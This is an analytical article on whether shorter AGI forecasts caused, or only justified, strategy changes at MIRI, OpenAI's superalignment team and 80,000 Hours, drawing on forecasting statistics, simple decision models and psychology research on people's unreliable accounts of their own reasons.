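# Short AI timelines as a stated reason for changes of strategy at alignment organizations

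## AI timelines, alignment organizations and what a stated reason is

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Since 2017, several organizations that work on it, or that steer people towards it, have changed what they do and have said publicly that advanced AI may arrive sooner than they once thought. The forecast may have caused a given change, alone or along with other causes, or it may be a presentable reason for something people had already decided on other grounds. The difference matters for predicting what an organization will do next, because a new forecast should change its strategy only if the strategy depends on the forecast.

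The forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans in nearly all fields.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has changed strategy more than once and given a different explanation each time. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive early. They concluded that relationships with existing AI groups mattered more, as did research that could produce results in time. MIRI added that it had "already been trending" in both directions for various reasons.

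Seven years later MIRI announced a much larger change, and the forecast was a less prominent reason for it. MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost much of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They had also seen a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in public without being dismissed, and politicians were taking the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. On timelines, MIRI wrote, "We already had short timelines". The forecast is still part of the argument, because whether research can succeed "in time" depends on how much time there is.

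A change of strategy here means a lasting shift in what an organization spends most of its staff, money or compute (computing power for training and running AI models) on. A stated reason is the reason an organization gives publicly for a decision. Organizations sometimes explicitly link a forecast to a decision, as MIRI did in 2017 when it wrote that its new estimate had "a few implications for our strategy". In other cases they only present the two side by side. MIRI's history page, for example, lists under 2017 a growing concern that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, next to a new set of research directions, and leaves readers to infer that one led to the other.

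Accounts written long after a decision also tend to be simpler. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research. In the 2024 update, MIRI had written that it began by trying to speed up smarter-than-human AI, and that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities. The simplification is understandable, since an appeal to donors has little room for history, but it is a good reason to give more weight to what an organization wrote near the time of a decision.

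### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year *t*, the probability F(*t*) that such AI exists by then. The median is the year in which F(*t*) reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year of arrival. "Short timelines" means substantial probability on arrival within about ten years, so a person can have short timelines even if their median is later than that.

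Two forecasters with the same median can disagree about how likely early arrival is. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a median of 2040. Anna gives 5% to arrival by 2030 and 95% to arrival by 2050. Ben is less certain and gives 25% to arrival by 2030 and 65% to arrival by 2050. A research program that needs until 2030 to produce results has a 5% chance of coming too late on Anna's forecast and a 25% chance on Ben's.

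A forecast can have a later median and still put more probability on very early arrival. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a case in a footnote. Giving weight to other people's opinions widens the writer's distribution and moves its median later, but also raises the probability of very short timelines.

Some published medians are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) gave an 80% probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and a median year of 2047 if it does. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2047 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than 50%, though this is approximate because medians across a panel don't multiply exactly.

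Comparing two different statistics can make it seem that forecasters have changed their minds when they haven't. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Washington Post compared the old modal year of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* with the new median of one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo. The forecasters concede that they had not reported the matching figures very prominently. When a distribution has a long tail of late years, its median usually falls after its mode, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Forecasters also make real revisions in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A timeline is therefore of little use without the date on which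 it was given.

Organizations add a further complication because they have no single distribution. In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, and their answers had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. A majority answered under ten years, and one researcher answered 52. In a group of ten with a median of 9 years, changing one answer from 12 years to 52 would raise the mean by four years and leave the median unchanged. The poll's median also summarizes the answers of different colleagues and doesn't show how unsure any one of them was.

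Forecasts given in words are less precise than those given in numbers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, based its turn towards AGI in 2025 partly on the claim that "AGI by 2030 is plausible" (80,000 Hours, 2025). Most people take "likely" to mean more than 50%, but "plausible" has no agreed minimum. A person can call something plausible at 10% or at 30%, and mostly means that it would be a mistake to plan as if it could not happen.

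Until January 2026, the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) on the 80,000 Hours website referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours explains in a note that AGI by 2030 remains plausible, but that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a majority of the probability. On this view, AGI by 2030 is plausible but not likely, because its probability is below 50%. AGI by 2035 may or may not be likely, because the probabilities for the two periods could add up to 40% or to 80%.

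On its strategy page, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will "likely" exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. Someone who gives such AI a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 can call it both "plausible by 2030" and "likely by 2040" without contradiction. However, 80,000 Hours warned in a note that it had chosen a conservative date to keep the page from going stale and that readers should not take it as a current forecast, so some stated timelines are not meant as anyone's best estimate.

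### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to accelerate the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that such AI would not be good by default, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. Its communications and governance teams now work towards an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and it still supports a small amount of technical research.

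OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its superalignment team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured up to then. It first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team at its launch. Sutskever played no role in directing it after Thanksgiving 2023, according to unnamed people familiar with its work cited in Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

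80,000 Hours reports that it started in 2011 and has more than 50 full-time staff, who run a website, a podcast, a video program and a job board, and give one-to-one advice. It does no alignment research. Its strategy is a choice about which problems to write about and which jobs to send people towards. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and on March 20, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that it was narrowing its work to those risks.

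### Five explanations

When an organization's forecast gets shorter and its strategy changes, the question is what it would have done if the forecast had not changed. Nobody can observe that directly. Five answers are worth distinguishing, and all of them can be illustrated by a family that plans a party in the garden but ends up holding it in a hall.

*The forecast caused the change.* The hosts had happily settled on the garden. Then the forecast turned to rain, and they booked the hall. If the forecast had stayed dry, they would have kept the party outside. An organization that fits this pattern should have a stable strategy until its forecast changes, and then change its strategy soon afterwards.

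*The forecast was a contributing cause.* Without it, the decision would have been different, later or smaller, but the forecast would not have been enough on its own. The hosts would have accepted either a 40% chance of rain or an uneven lawn that is hard on a grandmother's knees, but not both. If they mention only the rain, they speak truthfully but leave out the lawn.

*The organization was already moving that way, and the forecast sped it up.* Suppose the hosts were already comparing halls because the guest list had outgrown the garden. The forecast made them pay the deposit on Monday instead of at the end of the month. Strictly speaking, the forecast is also a contributing cause here, since the decision would otherwise have come later, but it affected only the timing. MIRI's 2017 remark about directions it was already taking points to this explanation. One would look for signs of the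 same drift in papers that predate the new forecast.

*One event changed both the forecast and the strategy.* Suppose a storm on Wednesday floods the garden. The hosts book the hall because of the flooding, and the storm also makes them expect rain on Saturday. A guest who hears about the forecast and the new venue on the same day will naturally connect them, but the hosts would have moved the party even if they had expected sunshine. For AI organizations, the obvious candidate for such an event is the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. MIRI said that the new models made some of its staff more pessimistic about how near dangerous AGI was, and that ChatGPT opened up the public discussion that made policy work look worthwhile. This explanation is the hardest to distinguish from one in which the forecast caused the change of strategy, because the dates fit both.

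*The forecast was an after-the-fact justification* for a decision that the organization would have made without it. The hosts never wanted to use the garden because neither of them wanted to mow it, but they tell the guests that the reason is the rain forecast. The forecast may be accurate, and the hosts may sincerely believe it, but if sun had been forecast, they would have given the heat as their reason.

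These explanations can apply to different parts of one change, or to different people who agreed to it. The MIRI researcher who expected AGI in 52 years had colleagues who expected it in under ten.

### The cases

| Date | Organization | Change | Stated forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | MIRI | Closer work with leading AI groups; more exploratory research kept out of public view | "Moderately higher probability" of AGI before 2035 than a year or two earlier |
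| 2023, announced in 2024 | MIRI | Policy and communications ahead of research | AGI in a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6 (staff poll, fall 2023) |
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI | New superalignment team with a four-year goal and a promise of 20% of compute secured to date | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" |
| March 20, 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Proactive effort concentrated on helping people work on AGI | AGI by 2030 "plausible" |

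## Theory: how a shorter timeline can change the best strategy

A new forecast is a reason to change plans only if it changes which plan is best. If AGI arriving in ten years instead of twenty would make every available plan half as good, an organization would have worse prospects but the same best plan. The best plan can change when some plans lose a larger share of their value than others, and a simple model can show how much larger.

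### Research or a campaign: a worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An organization must spend its whole budget on either alignment research or a political campaign for a policy that would prevent the danger by other means. Success at either would be worth the same. Research has to succeed before AGI arrives, while the campaign's chance of success, *q*, is the same whenever AGI arrives.

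Let *t* be the median number of years until AGI and *r* the median number of years until research succeeds. Suppose that both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that the event happens in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, is the same every year. AGI then arrives at a rate of ln 2/*t*, and research succeeds at a rate of ln 2/*r*. If the two are independent, the chance that research finishes first is its share of the combined rate:

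P = (1/*r*) / (1/*r* + 1/*t*) = *t*/(*t* + *r*)

| Median years to AGI (*t*) | Median years to research success (*r*) | Chance that research finishes first | Better plan if *q* = 2% | Better plan if *q* = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | Research | Research |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | Research | Research |
| 20 | 50 | 0.29 | Research | Research |
| 10 | 50 | 0.17 | Research | Campaign |

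The campaign is the better plan only if AGI is ten years away, the research probably needs fifty years, and the chance of political success is 20%. Changing any one of these figures to its other value makes research the better plan. A short timeline therefore favors the campaign here only when the research is also difficult and there is political openness.

In general, the campaign is better when *t* is less than *rq*/(1 − *q*). With *r* = 50 and *q* = 20%, the threshold is 12.5 years, so an organization should change its plan if its forecast drops from 15 years to 10, but not if it drops from 20 to 15. With *r* = 10, the threshold is 2.5 years.

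The factor that changed last tends to look like the cause of a change in strategy. Suppose an organization has believed in *t* = 10 and *r* = 50 for years, and its political chances then rise from 2% to 20%. It switches to campaigning, though its forecast has not changed. The forecast is still a contributing cause, because with *t* = 20 the organization would have stayed with research. MIRI's remark that it already had short timelines before it turned to policy is compatible with this pattern.

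With other numbers, the forecast doesn't change which strategy is better. If the campaign has a 40% chance and research is difficult, the campaign is the better choice at both timelines. If an organization in that position said it switched because its forecast had just fallen from 20 years to 10, the forecast would be an after-the-fact justification.

### Dropping the assumptions

An exponential distribution allows research to succeed in its first week, but real research often has stages that people must complete in order. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Suppose research needs five years of groundwork before it can succeed, and then takes a median of ten more years. Its chance of finishing first is 0.56 with *t* = 20 and 0.35 with *t* = 10. Halving the timeline reduces that chance by 37%, compared with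 25% in the original model. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of his other considerations, and noted that examples from business suggest a scale of a couple of years at most.

The assumption of independence fails if the same AI progress that brings AGI closer also speeds up alignment research. The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *r*, so if better AI tools cut the timeline from 20 years to 10 and the research time from 50 years to 25, the chance of finishing in time stays at 0.29. This is the most favorable case for plans that hand work to future AI systems, like OpenAI's automated alignment researcher. In that case, a shorter timeline mainly harms research that only people can do.

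*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that safety research would keep pace. It uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other AI research pushes capabilities forward. Developers also need to evaluate risks, so that they know how far capabilities and the safe range each extend, and to hold back capabilities when necessary. When developers race, AI systems at each level of capability have less time to contribute to safety research before more capable systems replace them. Competition also gives developers an incentive to put both human and AI labor into capabilities. In the worked example, this would mean that *r* falls more slowly than *t*.

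A campaign that slows AI development also gives alignment researchers more time. The original model treats the campaign and research as competing options, and it assumes that a successful campaign solves the whole problem. Suppose instead that other people are already doing alignment research and that the organization can only raise the chance that this research finishes before AGI arrives. It can either cut the median research time by a tenth or run a campaign that has a 20% chance of delaying AGI. A successful campaign would either double the median time to AGI or add ten years to it. The table shows how many percentage points each option adds to the chance that research finishes first.

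| *t* | *r* | Cut research time by a tenth | 20% chance of doubling *t* | 20% chance of adding 10 years to *t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A campaign that might double the timeline beats research in every row. If its chance of success were 2%, it would lose in every row. The choice no longer depends on the timeline or the difficulty of research, only on the campaign's chance of success. A campaign that might add a fixed ten years beats research when AGI is ten years away and loses when it is twenty years away, however difficult the research is. In that case the choice depends on the forecast, provided the campaign's chance of success is high enough.

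A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argued that shorter timelines make alignment research less compelling and work on lengthening timelines more compelling. In the model, this holds if a campaign to lengthen timelines would add a fixed number of years, but not if it would slow progress by a fixed proportion. The commenter conceded that tractability, which in the model is the campaign's chance of success, also matters.

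A shorter timeline also doesn't always make extra research less valuable, because extra effort helps most when the outcome is uncertain. When *r* = 10, cutting the research time gains 2.6 points if AGI is ten years away and 2.3 points if it is twenty years away, because research would probably have finished within twenty years anyway.

### Slow projects and existing actors

A shorter timeline reduces the value of slow projects more than that of fast ones. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high school students is worth much less in the 2027 world, since the students would still be in education. Supporting candidates for state office is also worth less, because the candidates would have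 no time to rise to more influential positions. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist are worth most in the 2027 world.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that shorter timelines also favor research on today's AI methods, because AGI is then more likely to use them. Ord considered longer timelines in 2014, when a survey of experts put the median for roughly human-level AI at 2040. He wrote that work done decades ahead suffers from "nearsightedness", meaning that it may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growing the field or improving its direction could be worth ten times as much.

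Ord concluded that the best career advice might change over the coming decades, from building a movement, to gaining flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. On this view, an organization whose forecast stayed fixed at 2040 would still make this series of changes as 2040 got closer, and a shorter forecast would lead it to make them sooner.

Which actors matter also depends on the date. If full automation comes by 2027, Taylor and MacAskill expect one of the current leading American companies to develop transformative AI. By 2035, other companies, a government project or China might have overtaken them. Relationships with today's leading companies are therefore worth more on short timelines. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*), Ord applied the same reasoning to a European alternative to American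 AI. He said there would be no point in attempting one with two years left, but with ten years it could be the most important thing to work on.

Relying on existing actors has a downside if AGI comes late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently controls companies and governments. An organization that gives up some independence for access to a leading company has made a poor trade if another company leads ten years later.

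Some plans can work whether AGI arrives early or late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes "anytime" measures, which developers can apply whenever they become necessary, from foundational research, which could take many years but might improve safety more. Because timelines are uncertain and may be short, the paper recommends that developers have an anytime approach ready. Developers can do this without abandoning foundational research, so they can respond to a small chance of early AGI without treating it as the most likely case.

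### Leverage

A scenario can deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify if effort has more influence there. Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is correct. A scenario's priority then depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage. An organization that thinks AGI will probably come after 2028 may still reasonably plan for AGI in 2028 if its work would make several times as much difference in that scenario.

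There are several arguments that people have the most leverage if timelines are short. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each additional person matters more. The risk that AI systems take control from humanity is probably higher, so there is more of it to reduce. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* added that people can aim their work more accurately at a world that resembles the present one, and that they think more practically about near events.

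Longer timelines also have advantages. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of such growth, from 2027 to 2035, would multiply its resources by two to six. They also expect longer timelines to bring a longer period in which AI systems can do human-level work under human control. Funders could then pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, without the delays of recruiting and training people.

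Taylor and MacAskill also argue that the usual comparison omits how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is good, so the value of such work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future. They estimated the future's value by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that these people don't go wrong in working out or combining their values. For 2027, Taylor's figures were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which gives 0.21.

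| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ by a factor of three to five for every date, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much less likely to have influence. Both rate the 2035 future as the best, 29% better than the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and 54% better on MacAskill's. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore be as valuable as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

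Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that this condition holds for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, and advise these people to focus on shorter timelines. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios around 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover and the improvements can matter. Their argument implies that a career adviser, a research group and a foundation with the same forecast could each be right to plan for a different decade.

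The estimates are too uncertain to rely on much. Taylor and MacAskill call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could easily have looked best if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on another day. The low value for 2045 depends heavily on their expectation that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, will have more influence by then. Their conceptual point is more secure than the estimates: anyone who wants to show that short timelines have the most leverage has to compare the futures at stake, as well as the amount of risk that work could remove.

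*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, works through one career decision. A person could start a policy job in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. With a point forecast of AGI-like AI at the end of 2033, the options are tied, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

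The essay then replaces the date of AGI with the dates of the decisions that will shape its effects. It uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. For decisions up to 2036, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, slightly less than the degree's 1.4 × 45 = 63.

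Finally, the essay triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem and the actors are easier to identify, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Immediate work then scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. The essay warns that these multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. But the early years need a multiplier of only 1.2 for immediate work to win, so the result holds even if the estimate of leverage is much too high. If the calculation leaves out leverage entirely, the degree wins.

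### Planning across a broad distribution

Most people are too uncertain about the date to base their plans on a single scenario. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to hold a wide distribution, because holding a narrow one implies seeing more clearly than nearly all of one's peers. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

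The spread of a forecast can change the best plan even when the median stays the same. In the original example, an organization chooses between research that takes a median of 50 years and a campaign with a 20% chance of success. If its forecast is a single exponential with a median of 11 years, its research has an 18% chance (11/61) of finishing in time, so it should campaign. A second organization gives equal weight to two exponential forecasts, with medians of 5 and 30 years. Its overall median is also about 11 years, but its research has a 9% chance under the first forecast and a 37.5% chance under the second. The average is 23%, so it should do research. Someone who knew only the two medians could wrongly conclude that one of the organizations was ignoring its forecast.

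Ord uses his own distribution to defend slow projects. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so he concludes that a book project keeps 80% of its expected value. This is correct if the whole benefit comes at the five-year mark. If the benefit is spread evenly over the following twenty years, and the chance of transformative AI stays at one in five for every five-year period, the book keeps only about 53%. According to Wiblin, Ord later said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, and argued that it is still the better choice if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative.

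Ord also recommends hedging, by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments do too little of this, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too much. The commenter who argued for the leverage of short timelines disagreed about the second group, giving a 25% chance to full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AGI came late than work aimed at long timelines would be if AGI came early. Forethought partly agrees, because urgent projects can build a research community that later turns to other problems, but points out that postponing work for long timelines sometimes has drawbacks. A safety community in China, for example, would probably take many years to develop.

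In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compared the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take longer than a year. It would be a mistake to believe whichever expert is most convenient, or to avoid the earthworks because the builders would feel foolish if the volcano erupted before they finished. Their regret wouldn't show that starting the earthworks was the wrong decision at the time.

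Ord recommends that the field cover every plausible period while individuals specialize in the one where they are best placed to help. If organizations follow this advice, their strategies are poor evidence of their forecasts. A group with a median forecast of 2038 might work only on scenarios before 2030 because its staff can act immediately and others are preparing for later dates. Its best strategy could then change when another group opens or closes, even if nobody's timeline changes.

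## Experiments and field studies on whether stated reasons are real causes

Outsiders rely heavily on the reasons an organization gives for its strategy, because the strategy itself is poor evidence of the organization's forecast. Those reasons can be wrong because the decision-makers don't know why they made the decision, or because they know and would rather say something else. Psychologists have mostly studied the first problem, and in individuals. Researchers who study companies usually can't tell which problem they are seeing.

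### What people know about their own reasons

Experimenters control the conditions under which people choose, so they can work out what affected a choice and compare it with the reasons people give. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

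People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. The experimenters cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had made the extract more moving.

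Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for a reason, they judge which causes would be plausible, as an outsider would, instead of searching their memory for the cause. To test this idea, experimenters varied five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated her, and then reported how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted the influences from brief descriptions of the facts.

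When participants rated the applicant's intelligence, their reports of what had influenced them correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and outsiders' predictions correlated at 0.98. When participants rated how much they liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Participants were accurate about their own reasons only when common knowledge would have given them the right answer.

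Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's account of their own reasons is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, an organization that says it turned to AI because AGI seemed close gives little evidence that it knows its own reasons, since most readers would have guessed the same. Details that an outsider could not have guessed are more useful, such as which alternative the organization rejected and who disagreed.

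Memory of earlier opinions is also unreliable. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students discussed busing to integrate schools, and a student working for the experimenters argued against whatever view the others in the group held. Most of those who had favored busing came to oppose it. On average, they then recalled having opposed it from the start, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the answers against the original questionnaire. Someone who says they always had short timelines, or that their timelines recently became shorter, could sincerely be making the same mistake.

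Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some limits of these results. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that an influence in their experiments may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient. For example, students who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. A student who explained "my mother uses Tide" may have given a real cause and left out another. Public explanations of a strategy can be incomplete in the same way.

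*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also criticized the comparison with outsiders. A participant who remembers her reason and an outsider who guesses it correctly will give the same answer, so their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing too. Other critics reanalyzed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests and concluded that participants did have some access to their reasons.

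Most of the early experiments compared groups, so they could not show that any particular person had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had rejected, and asked why they chose it.

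Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Counting trials in which they reported it only later, the figure was no more than 26%. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Participants explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, while others described the face they had originally picked, so the real choice still influenced some explanations. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were afraid to say so.

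Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this method as a way to revive research that had stalled since Nisbett and Wilson's widely cited 1977 article. The result matters to readers of strategy documents because it shows that a confident and detailed explanation can still be false. But the participants had made a quick choice with no consequences, and had no notes to consult.

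### How organizations explain themselves

In 1975, the organizational researcher Barry Staw tested whether people's descriptions of a group depend on what they are told about its results. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) reports that 60 students worked in groups on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes. Staw then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done poorly, regardless of their actual results. Students who thought their group had succeeded described themselves and the group more favorably. Another 60 students, who had only read and listened to a description of a group at work, showed the same pattern. Staw argued that researchers who link organizational success to traits such as team cohesion may only be measuring people's theories about what success requires.

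McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, noted that Staw's groups had existed for only half an hour, so their members had little information besides the feedback. Downey, Chacko and McElroy (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, therefore repeated the experiment and included groups that had worked together for 12 weeks. This shared history mattered less than they had expected, and feedback still shaped how members described their groups. Moody later combined 43 samples with 4,013 participants and found the same bias overall. Its size depended partly on when people learned about the performance and whether they were rating a leader, a group or themselves.

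People who explain a past decision about AI timelines know how fast AI has progressed since. Someone explaining a 2017 decision in 2026 knows that ChatGPT appeared in between, and concern about early AGI now looks like foresight. If progress had stalled, the same person might remember the other arguments more clearly. An explanation written before the outcome was known avoids this bias.

In 1984, Salancik and Meindl studied how chief executives explained their firms' performance in 18 years of annual reports to shareholders. Executives of firms with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more than executives of stable firms did, and seemed reluctant to blame events they could not control. When they did blame such events, they also announced changes of executives, which suggested that management was dealing with the problem. Salancik and Meindl concluded that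 these executives lacked real control and were trying to appear to have it. The firms that explained themselves in this way also did better afterwards.

Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, studied shareholder letters from public utilities and also found managers taking credit for good outcomes. They noted that researchers disagreed about whether managers do this to impress readers or because they sincerely see events that way. The letters alone can't settle the question, because both kinds of manager would write the same thing.

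The study of unstable firms is a reason not to treat an alignment organization's admission of failure as proof of candor. A statement such as "Our old plan was not working, AI is arriving sooner than we thought, and here is our new plan" combines an admission, an outside event and a response. It may be completely true, but a leader trying to reassure donors that someone is in control would write the same thing.

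Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972) that a solution sometimes exists before the problem. Their main example was universities. In organizations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and changing participants, they wrote, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions arise more or less independently, and how they are matched depends largely on timing. A staff member who has wanted a new computer for years will propose it whenever a problem comes up that a computer might solve. In the model's computer simulations, organizations often made decisions that resolved no problem, because the problems had not yet become attached to the decision or had already moved to another one.

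Staff at an alignment organization might also have a solution in mind before the problem appears. Suppose a few of them have long wanted to do policy work, and then everyone's forecast becomes shorter. They propose policy work as the response, and the announcement cites the forecast. One could check whether this happened by looking for the same proposal in older documents with a different argument attached. The model is no evidence that it did, because a simulation can show that such a process is possible but not how common it is.

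### What carries over to nonprofits and AI companies

None of the percentages can be applied to strategy documents. People missed most of the switched faces, but that doesn't mean most strategy documents give false reasons. Leaders may argue about a strategy for months and leave drafts, budgets and emails behind, so they have more than a feeling to consult when they explain it later.

The experiments on individuals apply better to small nonprofits than to large companies, because a few people's beliefs can decide a small nonprofit's strategy. Even there, several people who agreed to the same plan for different reasons often write the public explanation together, and none of these experiments tested that situation. In an AI company, the people who propose a safety team and the executives who give it money and compute may also have different reasons. Nonprofits have to persuade donors, while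 companies have to persuade investors, regulators and the researchers they want to hire.

People who work on AI risk talk about forecasts constantly, so a shorter forecast is an obvious and respectable explanation for almost any change. Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests that they would probably cite it if it were the cause, but might well cite it even if it were not.

### Process tracing

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a one-time decision, such as a declaration of war, that they can't repeat under other conditions. One method they use is process tracing, in which they work out what each possible explanation implies about the course of events and then look for evidence on the points where these implications differ.

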